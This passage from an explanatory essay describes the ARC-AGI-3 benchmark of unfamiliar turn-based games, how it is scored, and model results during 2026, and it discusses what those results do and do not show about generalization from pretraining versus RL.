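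The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, gave one explanation for the demand in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By its account, developers can automate a domain if the pretrained model knows enough about it and a program can check the answers exactly. Extending a model to a new domain therefore requires expensive work to collect knowledge and build checkers. The foundation argues that human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way.

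Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and founded his own company, made a similar criticism in November 2025, telling Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but who will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He suspected that laboratories were choosing RL environments to improve their benchmark scores, which would explain why models score well on tests but still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

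If Sutskever is right, the laboratories had a subtler version of the old Atari problem, because their training tasks resembled the tests too closely. But neither he nor the foundation reported an experiment, and within a year models improved enormously on a test designed to prevent such resemblance.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys or select a cell. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation included a game only if at least two of ten people could finish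 it the first time they saw it.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, because the foundation believes models had overfitted to its two earlier tests. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the correct code for the colours in those tests without being told it. To keep the new games distinct, the designers checked whether a single short program could solve two of them.

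The score measures how few actions a player needs compared with people. For a level that takes a typical successful player h actions and the model a actions, it is

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100 percent. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

The scores below are for 55 of the private games. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. The March figures come from *ARC-AGI-3* and the September figures from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and in *Fable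 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Date | Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | – |

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. To play this efficiently, GPT-6 Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its plans, in a compact notation of its own.

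The two setups differ mostly in memory. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 percent even when told to reason as little as possible. Without it, the model never scored above 62.7 percent, however much it reasoned. A low score in the standard setup can therefore mean that the model failed to write down something it had worked out.

The way a model receives the screen may matter as well. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave the same model one opening level in several forms, testing each form once. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when the level was a table of numbers. It succeeded in 12 to 24 actions with an image, and in 6 with an image, a description of the layout and the ability to write code. Banwait then built a system around a freely available model on one graphics processor, with hand-written code to analyse the screen, and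 it scored 16.53 on private games. The foundation had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about perception. It found that a specially designed program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one public game but left it at 0 on another, and argued that the format of the screen was not what limited models.

### From Sonic to ARC-AGI-3

Like the Retro Contest, ARC-AGI-3 used hidden material made for the test, let the player learn during play, and counted the player's early mistakes against it. The organizers of both worried about methods designed for the test. ARC Prize's main leaderboard excludes systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, whereas the Retro Contest allowed tricks specific to Sonic.

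But ARC-AGI-3 requires much broader generalization. Sonic's rules and controls stayed the same from training to test, and agents earned reward along the way. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules change from game to game, and the only sign of success is finishing a level. At launch, the foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as a typical person, so it got 50 actions on a level that people finish in 10, compared with a million timesteps in Sonic. The model also learns differently, because its weights stay fixed during the test, like those of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, and it relies on what it has seen and written so far.

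Counting only actions favours a player that can think for a long time between moves. ARC Prize spent about $18,800 on the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. The games are also simpler than most real work, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every game has a definite end. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that the model is generally intelligent. The result is very strong evidence for the narrower claim that an AI system can learn a new game as quickly as a person, which the Sonic agents clearly failed to do.

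The score is much weaker evidence about RL. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, and the score reflects all three. The ARC Prize Foundation can keep its private games secret, but it cannot inspect a company's training data, so it cannot tell how many similar games a model practised on. GPT-6 Astra's success might come from a better pretrained model, RL on a wider range of tasks, or both.

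Results for other systems provide only hints. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, pretrained models without training in reasoning still did badly in March 2026 on the foundation's first and easiest test, so pretraining alone does not seem to be enough. RL without a language model has had some success. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that StochasticGoose, an RL agent with an image-processing network, was the best AI system in a July 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, scoring 12.58 percent. The preview used an earlier version of the test, so this score cannot be compared with those of the language models. The systems also differ in size, training data and computing power.

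The Sonic paper compared joint training with training from scratch. The equivalent for GPT-6 Astra would be to give a network of the same size the same RL training without pretraining. That comparison might reveal little about generalization, because a network that produces text at random would almost never complete a task and so would have almost no reward to learn from.
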